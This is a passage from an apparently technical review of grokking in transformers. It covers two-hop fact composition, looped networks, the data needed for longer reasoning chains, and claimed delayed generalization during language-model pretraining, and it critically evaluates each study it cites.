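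A network that has learned to look up one fact and then another should pass both tests, since it knows every atomic fact involved.

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer on the atomic facts and 273,600 two-hop facts. Training accuracy passed 99% at around 14,000 steps, but in-distribution accuracy had not exceeded 9.2% by then. It kept improving and was almost perfect after about 700,000 steps, roughly 50 times as many. Out-of-distribution accuracy stayed at zero through 2 million steps.

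The in-distribution result meets most of the criteria for grokking. Held-out accuracy was still poor when training accuracy saturated, and it rose only after a very long delay. It is less clear that the rise was abrupt, because Wang and colleagues describe steady improvement over the extended training. With their settings, the timescale of weight decay was 100,000 steps, so the run was long enough for weight decay to matter, and stronger weight decay did make generalization faster.

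### The two-hop ratio

The speed of generalization depended mainly on the two-hop ratio, which is the number of two-hop facts in the training data divided by the number of atomic facts they are built from. In the run above, it was 273,600 / 38,000 = 7.2. Higher ratios gave faster generalization, and at a ratio of 18, in-distribution accuracy reached 96.7% before training accuracy saturated, so there was practically no delay.

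Dataset size had no such effect. When Wang and colleagues added entities but kept the ratio at 9, the gap between the training and test curves, measured in epochs, stayed about the same. Larger networks needed fewer training steps but otherwise behaved like smaller ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the training data matters for grokking, and that earlier work was wrong to emphasize a critical data size.

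The disagreement with the arithmetic experiments is smaller than it appears. Each of the 38,000 facts leads to an entity that has, on average, 19 such facts of its own, so about 722,000 in-distribution two-hop facts are possible. A ratio of 7.2 covers 38% of them and a ratio of 18 covers 95%. Adding entities at a fixed ratio leaves this share unchanged. In modular arithmetic, "dataset size" also meant the share of a fixed table that the network saw in training. Both sets of experiments are consistent with the idea that coverage of the possible combinations determines how quickly networks generalize. Because every entity had 20 relations, the two-hop experiments cannot separate the effect of coverage from that of the ratio.

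### The two-hop circuit

Wang and colleagues used two methods to study how the network computes its answers. The logit lens passes a hidden vector from a middle layer straight to the output layer, which shows the token that the vector most resembles. Causal tracing tests whether a vector affects the answer. The researchers run the network on one question, run it again with one token changed, copy a single hidden vector from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes.

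After grokking, the network answers a question (h, r₁, r₂) in these steps:

1. The lower layers look up the first fact. By layer 5, the vector at the position of r₁ encodes the bridge entity.
2. At the position of r₂, the network carries r₂ up to layer 5 without yet using it.
3. The upper layers bring the bridge entity and r₂ together, look up the second fact and produce the answer.

The bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 when the delay began, but swapping the vector there for another had very little influence on the answer. During the delay, this influence grew steadily and r₂ became readable at layer 5. The network had therefore been finding the bridge entity without using it, because it lacked the second lookup. Before the second lookup formed, the network had most likely memorized which answer goes with each combination of three tokens.

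Wang and colleagues explain the change by circuit efficiency, and roughly measure a circuit's complexity by the number of facts it stores. A memorizing circuit stores every atomic fact and every two-hop fact in the training data. The generalizing circuit stores all 40,000 atomic facts in the lower layers. In the upper layers, it stores a second copy of the atomic facts that serve as second hops, of which there are at most 38,000.

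| Two-hop ratio | Two-hop facts in training | Facts stored by memorizing | Most facts stored by generalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 136,800 | 176,800 | 78,000 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 78,000 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 78,000 |

The generalizing circuit's advantage grows with the ratio. Doubling the number of entities doubles every count, so the ratio and the advantage stay the same. Unlike the circuit for modular addition, the generalizing circuit here has to store facts, so the amount it must store grows with the number of entities.

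### Why the second fact is out of reach

The need for a second copy also explains the out-of-distribution failure. To answer an atomic question about one of the 2,000 facts, the network needs that fact only in its lower layers. The fact is never the second hop in training, so the network doesn't learn to store it in the upper layers too. When a two-hop question uses the fact as its second hop, the lower layers find the bridge entity and pass it on, as Wang and colleagues confirmed, but the upper layers have no entry for the fact. Computation in a transformer runs only upwards through the layers, so the network cannot send the bridge entity back down to where the fact is stored.

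If this explanation is right, a task that needs two facts at once, rather than one after the other, should not have the problem. Wang and colleagues tested this with a comparison task, in which the network learns values such as people's ages and must predict whether the first of two people is younger than, older than or the same age as the second. There were 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and again some of the atomic facts never appeared in a comparison during training. The network again generalized only after training long past memorization, but this time it also generalized out of distribution. Its circuit retrieves both values in parallel in the lower layers and compares them in the upper layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

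In a harder version, Wang and colleagues withheld the attribute values of some entities and gave the network only comparisons between those entities and others. The network had to find a connection through two further entities. A grokked transformer reached 99.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and had inferred most of the withheld values without being trained to. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3%. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are little guide to how current systems would perform.

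### Which hop has to be familiar

Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution test used two unfamiliar facts at once, so it could not show how the two hops differ. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar facts. Their networks first memorized the training data, then generalized to in-distribution questions, and later began to answer questions with an unfamiliar first fact and a familiar second one. They never learned to answer questions with an unfamiliar second fact.

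Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the four-way test with the same 40,000 atomic facts, a two-hop ratio of 7.2 and 273,600 training compositions. They trained for 3.5 million steps, long enough to answer most objections that the network just needed more time.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | 100% |
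| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | over 80% |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | almost zero |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | almost zero |

Success on a two-hop question depends on whether the second fact appeared as a second hop in training. Ye and colleagues showed this most directly by removing some facts from the second position in all training examples while leaving them in the first. The network then failed on exactly those test questions that needed those facts as second hops, and its performance on the others did not change. Facts that appeared more often as second hops in training also became usable earlier.

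The hops differ because a transformer processes tokens from left to right. The hidden vector at r₁ depends only on h and r₁, so it is the same whether the question ends there or continues to r₂. Training on an atomic fact therefore directly shapes the vector that the first hop produces. The second hop has no such overlap, because it starts from an internal vector for the bridge entity instead of from the entity's token. Ye and colleagues call success with an unfamiliar first fact illusory, a side effect of this overlap. The answers are still correct, but the ability is fragile, since it appeared when 80% of the atomic facts were in-distribution but not when 50% or 30% were.

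Both studies also examined how the network represents the bridge entity during the delay. Ye and colleagues compared layer-5 vectors for the same bridge entity across different questions. The vectors pointed in scattered directions during memorization, then clustered as in-distribution accuracy rose. Vectors from unfamiliar first facts joined the cluster later, around when the network began to answer those questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector in one question with a vector for the same entity from another context. As test accuracy improved, the answer stayed the same after the swap more and more often.

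A consistent vector is not enough for generalization, however. In larger networks and on three-hop questions, Ye and colleagues found that the vectors converged early while accuracy was still low, so the network also had to learn how to use them. In the memorization stage, the correct in-distribution bridge entity could already be read with the logit lens in 92.1% of cases, although the network hardly generalized. Finding the bridge entity in a language model's middle layers is therefore weak evidence of two-hop reasoning.

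Zhang and colleagues examined what the upper layers learn from atomic facts. For a single fact, the answer is already present by layer 5, and a linear map from that layer reproduces the final layer's vector almost exactly. Blocking attention from layers 6 to 8 to the subject entity hardly affected these answers, whereas blocking their attention to the bridge entity reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. The upper layers are therefore trained to pass an answer on, but not to look up facts that never serve as second hops.

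They then tried to repair the fault directly. They gave layers 6 to 8 the out-of-distribution atomic facts as hidden vectors, in the form these layers would receive them in a two-hop question, and trained the layers to produce the right answers. They added no new two-hop examples. After only 7,750 steps, accuracy improved substantially on both kinds of question that the model had failed throughout the main run. This is the best evidence that the missing second lookup causes the failure.

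### Sharing weights across layers

If the upper layers lack facts that the lower layers have, one remedy is to give both the same weights. A looped transformer does this by running a block of layers several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next. A fact learned for the first pass is therefore also available in the second. Wang and colleagues tried this by making the first four layers and the last four identical, in a run with a two-hop ratio of 12.6. The network began to generalize out of distribution, but much later than in distribution.

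In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested the idea systematically on the same kind of data, with 273,600 two-hop facts. A four-layer network that ran its layers once failed out of distribution. One that ran them twice succeeded after about 7,000 epochs, and one that ran them four times succeeded after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which uses as much computation as four layers run twice, never answered an out-of-distribution question correctly. It could recover the bridge entity on these questions but could not complete the second hop. The network that ran its layers four times memorized first, generalized in distribution much later, and improved out of distribution only when in-distribution accuracy was almost perfect.

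Sharing weights works only if the bridge entity returns to the lower layers in a form they can use. In the standard network of Zhang and colleagues, the layer-5 vector for a bridge entity had almost no similarity to the layer-1 vector for the same entity when it was part of the input (a cosine of −0.003, where 1 means the same direction). In their looped network, the cosine was 0.81. The looped network answered 97% of questions correctly when one fact, in either position, was unfamiliar, and 84% when both were. In an appendix to the same study, a shared-weight network reached only about 60% on questions with two unfamiliar facts, so accuracy varies between runs. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, looped networks scored 74 to 79% when only the second fact was unfamiliar and 62 to 66% when both were.

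More varied training data can shorten the delay before generalization. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a weight-sharing transformer that needed about 100,000 steps to fit its training data and a million to become reliable out of distribution. They then added training examples that paired each unfamiliar fact with a familiar one, once as the first hop and once as the second. With these examples, the network could answer questions combining two of the unfamiliar facts within 300,000 steps, and it still reached its correct answers through the bridge entity in the same way. They argue from this that the reasoning path exists early on for well-covered facts, and that grokking slowly connects the remaining facts to it rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

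When He and colleagues added the unfamiliar facts only as second hops, the accuracy curves still looked like grokking, but correct answers no longer coincided with a correctly recovered bridge entity in the middle layers. They call this fake grokking. Their test for the circuit relies on the logit lens, which can miss a bridge entity that the network uses. But the networks also behaved differently when He and colleagues later fine-tuned them on new facts, which makes it more likely that the internal difference was real.

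Most large language models in use are not looped, so the results for standard transformers are more relevant to fine-tuning. These results suggest that a model that learns a fact only as an isolated statement may remain unable to use it as the second step of two-hop reasoning, however long training lasts.

### Longer chains need far more data

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the question to chains of three and four facts. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from random weights on facts and questions in simple English, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". Their larger dataset had 500 people and 20 relations. They started with 20,000 two-hop questions, which were enough for 99.9% accuracy on held-out questions, and increased the number of three- and four-hop questions until accuracy exceeded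 80%.

| Chain length | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Needed with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | not applicable |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

Accuracy was 6.3% with a million four-hop questions and 100% with two million. Yao and colleagues traced the need for so much data to the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the network learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000. As chains get longer, the required share of all possible questions falls from at most a half to a quarter and then an eighth, but the number of possible questions grows so fast that the amount of data needed still rises steeply. Three chain lengths are limited evidence for exponential growth, although a smaller dataset showed the same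 pattern, with multiples of 5 and 20 instead of 10 and 100.

The curriculum started with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages. Mixing all the lengths from the beginning helped much less. With a curriculum, the network first builds the early lookups and then adds the later ones in higher layers.

In the trained network, successive layers found successive entities in the chain. Yao and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of relations, a transformer needs at least k/(8pdH) layers for k hops, where p is the numerical precision in bits, d the width and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the starting entity. For a network of this size (width 768, 12 heads) with 32-bit numbers, the denominator is about 2.4 million, so the bound does not rule out a single layer for any chain of practical length. The layer-by-layer measurements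 are much better evidence that longer chains need more depth.

Yao and colleagues found that a network trained on too few combinations did not learn the rule within their runs, which lasted only 20,000 to 40,000 steps. They report that this data requirement persisted when they started from pretrained GPT-2 and when they used larger versions of it, up to 770 million parameters. They did not set out to measure a grokking delay, but their finding is relevant because a delay can be measured only if the network eventually learns the rule.

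### Training on every token

In most of these symbolic experiments, the network learned only to predict the final answer. A language model is trained to predict every token, and many tokens are not determined by what comes before them. After "Anna's mother's", the next word could be "birthplace", "employer" or any other relation. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested whether this makes a difference.

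Their world consists of two separate sets of 500 entities, with 5,000 atomic facts in each. The training data contain all 10,000 atomic facts but only 10,000 two-hop sentences, all about the first set. Questions about the second set are therefore out of distribution in both hops. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, a looped one and an earlier improved loop design each answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly under either kind of training. The plain looped network's failure does not contradict Kohli and colleagues, whose experiments used a two-hop ratio of 7.2, compared with only 2 here. Doubling the ratio to 4 was still not enough.

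Zhang and Chen therefore designed a family of looped networks called Baton. After the first pass, a Baton network converts its prediction of the bridge entity back into an ordinary token embedding, the vector that represents that entity in the input. The second pass can then process it exactly like the subject of an atomic fact. When Zhang and Chen passed on the raw hidden vector instead, out-of-distribution accuracy was at most 3%, even though the first pass had predicted the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions.

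The most stable of the designs that worked under both kinds of training reached a mean accuracy of 99% when trained on answers alone, and kept it. When it was trained on every token, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average over six random seeds, then fell to 49% by the end, with final levels between 14% and 86%. The loss occurred in the second hop. At the end, the model still retained all the atomic facts, and in nearly all runs it still identified the right bridge entity for most questions.

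Random variation in which relation came next in the training sentences caused part of the decline, but a decline remained when Zhang and Chen replaced those targets with the ideal probabilities. It disappeared when they also stopped training on the non-answer tokens of the two-hop sentences, and accuracy then stayed at 99 to 100% in all six seeds. They do not know how these tokens damage the second hop. The experiment covers only one artificial language and small networks, but it shows that generalization can appear and then fade while the training data stay the same, so the last checkpoint of a very long run may be worse than an earlier one.

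### Grokking on facts from Wikipedia

*2WikiMultiHopQA*, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, has only about 0.5 two-hop facts for each atomic fact. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) raised this ratio by using a language model to generate more facts and questions. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, the data grew from 120 atomic and 60 two-hop facts to 1,000 atomic and 8,000 two-hop facts, a ratio of 8. For composition questions, which chain facts as Wang and colleagues did, it grew from 200 atomic and 100 two-hop facts to 800 atomic and 5,000 two-hop facts, a ratio of 6.25. Some of the generated facts were false, but Abramov and colleagues argue that this can even help, because the network has to rely on the structure of the relations.

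They trained an eight-layer transformer for up to about 300,000 steps and report the best of three runs. On facts written as short triplets, the results were:

| Task | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy without added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 96% | 59% |
| Composition | 93% | 7% | 3% |

On the original comparison data, the network reached 100% training accuracy and showed no later improvement. With the added data, out-of-distribution accuracy on comparisons rose clearly, but only late in training. The starting accuracy is less impressive than it looks because guessing on yes-or-no questions gives about 50%. Using full Wikipedia paragraphs slowed learning and brought only modest out-of-distribution gains.

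Wang and colleagues found the same split in their artificial world, where transformers generalized out of distribution on comparison but not on composition. The 7% also shows that a ratio above the level at which grokking occurred elsewhere does not remove the second-hop problem. Abramov and colleagues attribute the gains to a generalizing circuit, but their main evidence is the accuracy curves, and they leave detailed analysis of the network's internals on real-world data to future work.

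Abramov and colleagues trained their eight-layer network from scratch on real-world text supplemented with generated text, so the study does not test a pretrained model. The title and the label "Grokked GPT2-small" in the results could suggest otherwise, since GPT-2 is also the name of a released pretrained model. They leave pretraining as a question for later work and expect that it could speed up the move from memorization to generalization.

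## Delayed generalization during the pretraining of language models

To study whether fine-tuning can produce a delay, it helps to know whether the model has already moved partway from memorization to generalization during pretraining. But measuring a grokking delay requires a training set and a held-out set for the same task, and pretraining provides neither.

A language model trains on most of its text about once, whereas a network learning modular addition trains on every pair in its training set thousands of times. Each new passage is therefore effectively a test example when the language model first processes it, so training and test loss stay close together. The model also trains on next-token prediction, while researchers mostly care about other tasks, such as answering maths questions. And the text is so varied that the loss settles early on some of it and late on the rest. Researchers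 looking for grokking in pretraining therefore have to construct substitutes for the memorized and held-out sets, and their results depend heavily on how they do it.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, used the overall pretraining loss in place of training accuracy. They trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens and tested at intervals whether it could copy. Each test input contained 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the beginning of one of them, and the model had to complete it. The loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens. Copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and surged at around 15 billion. With three different batch sizes, copying appeared after roughly the same number of steps (about 38,000), although the models had been trained on very different amounts of text by then.

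The model's ability to copy random tokens rose late and abruptly, but a flat training loss does not mean that the model has memorized its text, and copying random tokens is not a held-out part of the training task. Lv and colleagues accept that the training loss is an imperfect guide. They add that a score for how well the model uses earlier context in ordinary text stopped changing after about 4,000 steps. This score is closer to a training measure for copying, but it still involves no memorized examples.

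### Local delays in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied a much larger model and tried to recover the missing comparison by sorting the data into groups. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router in each layer picks a few of them for each token. Its developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the whole of pretraining. Li and colleagues took ten, evenly spaced between step 5,000 and step 1.1 million. For each of four domains (mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry), they drew 10,000 passages from the pretraining data and chose a standard benchmark. They then proceeded in three steps:

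1. They dated the memorization of each passage. A passage counts as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its average loss per token stays below a threshold ε and within 0.05 of its final value.
2. They dated the generalization of each benchmark question, as the first checkpoint after which the model answers it correctly with at most one later error. They concentrated on questions that the model did eventually answer reliably.
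3. They grouped passages by date and questions by date, then matched each group of passages to one group of questions so that the texts in matched groups were as similar in meaning as possible.

For mathematics, Li and colleagues show four matched pairs. The ratio in the last column is the second date divided by the first.

| Passages memorized by step | Matched questions reliable by step | Delay (steps) | Ratio |
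|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 | 25 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 | 3.9 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 | 2.5 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 | 2.3 |

They call this local grokking. They found no global transition, in which the model first memorizes most of its data and later generalizes on most test questions, and they conclude that none exists in the pretraining of language models. Scores on mathematics and code began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized many more passages than it needed for commonsense and chemistry.

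Li and colleagues attribute the growing delays to difficulty, since harder material takes longer both to memorize and to generalize from. However, the delays shrink relative to the time of memorization. The checkpoints are also about 120,000 steps apart, so the true length of the first delay could be anything from almost nothing to 125,000 steps.

The first step uses a loose standard for memorization. Li and colleagues set the loss threshold ε separately for each domain so that 20 to 25% of the passages would qualify as memorized before the last checkpoint. In their checks on chemistry text, ε ranged from 1.5 to 2.0, so the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 14 to 22%. A model reciting a passage from memory would give it a probability close to 100%. The earliest group also qualified after less than half a percent of the training steps. If the data were in random order,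 the model could have read very few of those passages by then, so the early groups may simply contain predictable text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a low loss on text the model has not yet read comes from combining what it learned elsewhere, and that earlier work might have counted this as generalization.

The benchmark curves rise abruptly because the questions were sorted by when the model learned them. Suppose a model learns 1,000 questions at a steady rate, 100 more by each of ten checkpoints. Its overall accuracy rises in a straight line, but if the questions are grouped by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them reliably, each group's accuracy jumps suddenly. The abrupt rise would be evidence of a sharp transition only if overall accuracy jumped too. The delays depend on which groups are matched, and a comparison with randomly matched groups would show how much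 similarity in meaning contributes to them.

### Two measures of expert routing

The more original part of the study examines what happens inside the model after the loss on a passage has settled. Li and colleagues derived two measures from the router's choices, which record which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handled each passage.

Pathway distance measures how differently a model routes two passages through its experts. For each passage, the experts in each layer are ranked by average routing weight, and the top ones are kept until they carry 70% of the total. The numbers of those experts, listed layer by layer, form a string, and the distance between two passages is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. With three layers, 3,1-7-2 and 3,1-4-2 are one edit apart. After a group of passages had met the memorization criterion,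 the distances within it fell while its loss stayed flat, so the model was handling related passages more and more similarly. Early layers changed most, and in the last layer the distance rose. The overall change was modest, since the average across all domains stayed between about 520 and 560 edits. Distances between mathematics and code passages showed no downward trend, which is a good reason to doubt that a general change in routing explains the fall.

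Pathway consistency concerns a single passage and measures how smoothly its route runs from one layer to the next. Each expert k in layer ℓ has a vector v, the row of the router's weight matrix that scores that expert. Averaging these vectors with the routing weights g gives one vector for the layer,

e_ℓ = Σ_k g_ℓ,k · v_ℓ,k,

and the measure is built from the cosine similarity between e_ℓ and e_ℓ+1, averaged over the layers. The published formula subtracts this average from 1, which would make smoother routes score lower, whereas the results treat a higher score as smoother. Anyone who wants to reuse the measure will have to settle the sign first.

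Both measures tracked benchmark accuracy closely. Across the four domains, the correlation was between −0.93 and −0.98 for pathway distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. The correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.79 for training loss and from −0.58 to 0.55 for loss on separate validation text. A developer could compute the routing measures from training data alone, without running a benchmark.

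These correlations come from very few points. Li and colleagues used only the checkpoints after accuracy in a domain had begun its sustained rise, and the rank correlations they report are consistent with four to six checkpoints. Accuracy rises over that stretch almost by definition, so anything else that changes steadily, including the step number, will correlate with it. Their mathematical argument links simpler routing to a tighter bound on test error, but it assumes a router that never changes and experts that stay close to their random initial weights, so it doesn't explain the finding that routing changes during training.

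### The objection about LoRA

OLMoE's raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned each one with LoRA for three epochs before scoring it. They used worked maths problems for the mathematics benchmark, programming instructions for code, and general instructions for the other two domains. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues object to this fine-tuning in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. If a later checkpoint scores better, the model may have learned to solve the problems during the additional pretraining, or it may have become better at learning the skill from fine-tuning.

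Li and colleagues found similar correlations with a higher LoRA rank, but this doesn't answer the objection, because that check still involved fine-tuning. In a second experiment, which comes closer to answering it, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 55 million parameters on about 25 billion tokens and scored it on four commonsense benchmarks without any fine-tuning. Pathway distance again fell after memorization, consistency rose, and both correlated strongly with accuracy. This makes it less likely that LoRA produced the routing result, but no similar experiment supports the delays in the table above.

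### Grammar with and without exposure

Muckatira and colleagues also criticize Li and colleagues for having no validation split, and they designed their own experiment to include one. It uses BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The test requires no fine-tuning.

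For each pair they extracted the critical phrase, the shortest stretch that contains both the contrast and the context needed to judge it (here "this sketch" and "this sketches"). A pair counted as exposed if either version of its phrase appeared word for word in the run's training text. Exposed pairs were treated as training data, and the remaining, unexposed pairs as held-out data. The main runs trained a 60-million-parameter model for 2,000 steps on roughly 200 million tokens, with three random seeds and a checkpoint every 100 steps. The lag is the number of steps between the exposed pairs reaching 80% accuracy and the unexposed pairs reaching it.

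| Grammatical pattern | Example of the contrast | Lag (steps) | Seeds with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | this sketch / this sketches | 100 to 500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | a second set of the same kind | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | Paula references / Paula reference | 300 to 500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | the students perform / the student perform | 300 to 900 | 2 of 2 |
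| Irregular past forms | the mushroom went bad / gone bad | 500 to 600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There" as subject | there is soon to be / willing to be | 400 to 500 | 3 of 3 |

To test significance, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided the same pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes, and counted how often the lag was at least as long as the one they had observed. They found a lag in five of six sets and excluded the sixth from their main analysis. They had selected these six from BLiMP's 67 sets by removing patterns that the model learned too early or never learned well, and patterns with no suitable phrase or too few exposed pairs. The lag also appeared in models with 35 million and 130 million parameters, though its length varied.

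The random divisions rule out group size as the explanation, but word frequency could still explain the result. Phrases that appear somewhere in 200 million tokens usually consist of more common words than phrases that don't, and a model learns common words sooner. Exposed pairs could therefore be easier even if the model had memorized no phrases. The measure of exposure also ignores timing within the 2,000 steps, so a phrase counts as exposed even if it first occurs after the model has started to get the pair right.

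Inside the model, several things changed over the same period:

- The code length of the unexposed phrases, which is the number of bits needed to encode them using the model's predictions, fell mostly during the lag and little afterwards. The general training loss also dropped steeply at that time, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600, so almost any English phrase would have become cheaper to encode.
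- Subtracting the hidden vector for the unacceptable sentence from the one for the acceptable sentence gives a direction that represents the grammatical contrast. The average direction from exposed pairs became better at separating good from bad sentences among the unexposed pairs, except in the second subject-and-verb set, where it stayed near chance.
- These difference vectors spread over more independent directions after generalization.
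- Attention from the word that changes to the word that determines its form increased in a few heads. The largest increase was in one head of layer 2, where the attention weight from noun to determiner rose by 0.81.

These results fit a model that is learning rules of agreement, but unlike the deletion experiments for modular addition, they don't test whether these heads or directions produce the correct answers.

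### The four tests applied to pretraining

For the pattern with "there", Muckatira and colleagues give detailed timings from one run, in which accuracy on unexposed pairs reached 70% at step 800, 75% at step 1,100 and 80% at step 1,400. The exposed pairs reached the 80% threshold 400 or 500 steps earlier, so they must have passed it at step 900 or 1,000, when the unexposed pairs were at most about ten points behind. In the modular arithmetic runs, the gap at that stage was 80 points or more.

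The rise was also gradual. On the first determiner-and-noun set, the average log-probability margin in favour of the acceptable sentence climbed from −2.34 at step 200 to −0.82 at step 400, +0.57 at step 600 and +3.12 at step 2,000. At step 200, the model assigned the higher probability to the unacceptable sentence in most pairs.

| Test | Copying (Lv and colleagues) | OLMoE (Li and colleagues) | Grammar (Muckatira and colleagues) |
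|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated training accuracy | No, only a level loss | No, only a low and stable loss on selected passages | No, an 80% threshold |
| Poor held-out performance at that time | Yes | Only in groups sorted by date | No, at least for "there" |
| Long delay relative to memorization | About 3 times as many tokens | 2.3 to 3.9 times as many steps, leaving out the unresolved first pair | About 1.5 times as many steps for "there" |
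| Abrupt rise | Yes | Produced by the sorting | No |

None of the three experiments passes. The grammar experiment makes the soundest comparison, because it applies the same sentence test to both groups at every checkpoint, but its result resembles grokking the least. Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue and contrast it with the prolonged gap in the classical setting. The lag they report is better described as an early advantage on familiar phrases.

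### Sudden gains without memorization

Copying is the closest case to grokking in the table, and later work explains it more simply. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small for thousands of steps, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Because the probability itself jumped, the sudden change was not caused by scoring answers as either right or wrong.

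The jump coincided with new attention patterns, including the two that make up an induction circuit. To test whether these patterns were what the model had lacked, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint before the jump and forced up to 16 of its heads to use the attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump. This recovered most of the improvement, with every other weight unchanged. The ability appeared once the missing component was in place, and no memorized answers had to disappear first.

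Models of the same size acquired the ability at very different steps depending on the random seed, and some of the smallest never did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and models with 160 million and 410 million parameters acquired it with all ten seeds.

The order in which models acquire different abilities is much more regular. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks during the pretraining of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first exceeded a fixed accuracy on each task. Models learned copying first or nearly first, then changes of case, word forms such as "run" to "running", and translation, with multi-step problems towards the end. The rank correlation between any two models' orders was between 0.64 and 0.93, with a mean of 0.81, even though the families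 trained on different data. The correlation fell to about 0.5 when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score, so the regularity is in when a task becomes feasible at all.

Liu and colleagues built 38 of the tasks by chaining simpler ones, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in 3 before both. They measured the order in which tasks emerged, using about 20 checkpoints per model, so the results don't show how sudden each gain was. They do suggest that a late gain may have nothing to do with overfitting, since a model may have to learn the component skills before it can combine them.

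### What has already happened when fine-tuning starts

A model may have already gone through the transition that a given task needs during pretraining. The fine-tuning curves would then show no delay, even if there was a long one in pretraining. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck et al., 2026) connects the two stages more directly by studying how the order of tasks in pretraining affects later fine-tuning.

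The base model's score does not reliably show whether the transition has happened. OLMoE's raw checkpoints did badly on some benchmarks partly because they did not follow instructions, and such a model can improve sharply within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning by learning the expected answer format. Testing the component skills separately, with examples in the prompt as Liu and colleagues did, gives a better idea of what is missing, but it is only a rough check because 22 of their 76 comparisons broke the expected order. The choice of base model also matters for small models, because one may have made the jump when another that differs only in random seed has not.

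The OLMoE study's use of LoRA weakens it as evidence about pretraining but makes it useful for studying fine-tuning. Li and colleagues in effect ran the same short fine-tuning from ten pretraining checkpoints, and the later checkpoints gave better held-out scores. Continuing such runs past memorization could show where a delay in generalization comes from. If fine-tuning shows a long delay from an early checkpoint and none from a late one, then the model learned whatever removed the delay during the pretraining between those checkpoints.

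## How features learned in pretraining can remove the delay

The weight-norm explanations do not account for why a generalizing circuit takes so long to form. One possible reason is that the network first has to find useful features. A feature is a property of the input that a network's internal vectors represent, such as whether a number is even. The network that learned addition modulo 113 started with a random vector for each number and had to arrange these vectors into waves before it could add angles. It did not need to arrange them to memorize the examples, because a lookup table works with any distinct vectors. If finding features causes the delay, a model that already has the right ones could learn the rule about as fast as it memorizes the examples, and fine-tuning would show no delay.

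### Addition in GPT-2

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a pretrained model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on ordinary addition. The questions were short phrases such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, so that every number and sum was a single token. They used 80% of about 34,000 questions for training. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, the model answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly. The same architecture reached 94.44% when they trained it from scratch for 500 epochs.

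To find out how the fine-tuned model adds, the researchers wrote its scores for the possible answers as a sum of waves along the number line. The scores contained long waves and also strong short ones, with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the wave with period 2 peaks at even numbers and the wave with period 10 peaks at numbers ending in 8. The long waves raise the scores of numbers near 108 without singling one out. Added together, the waves give 108 the highest score. Unlike addition modulo 113, ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, so the model needs both the rough size of the answer and its last digit.

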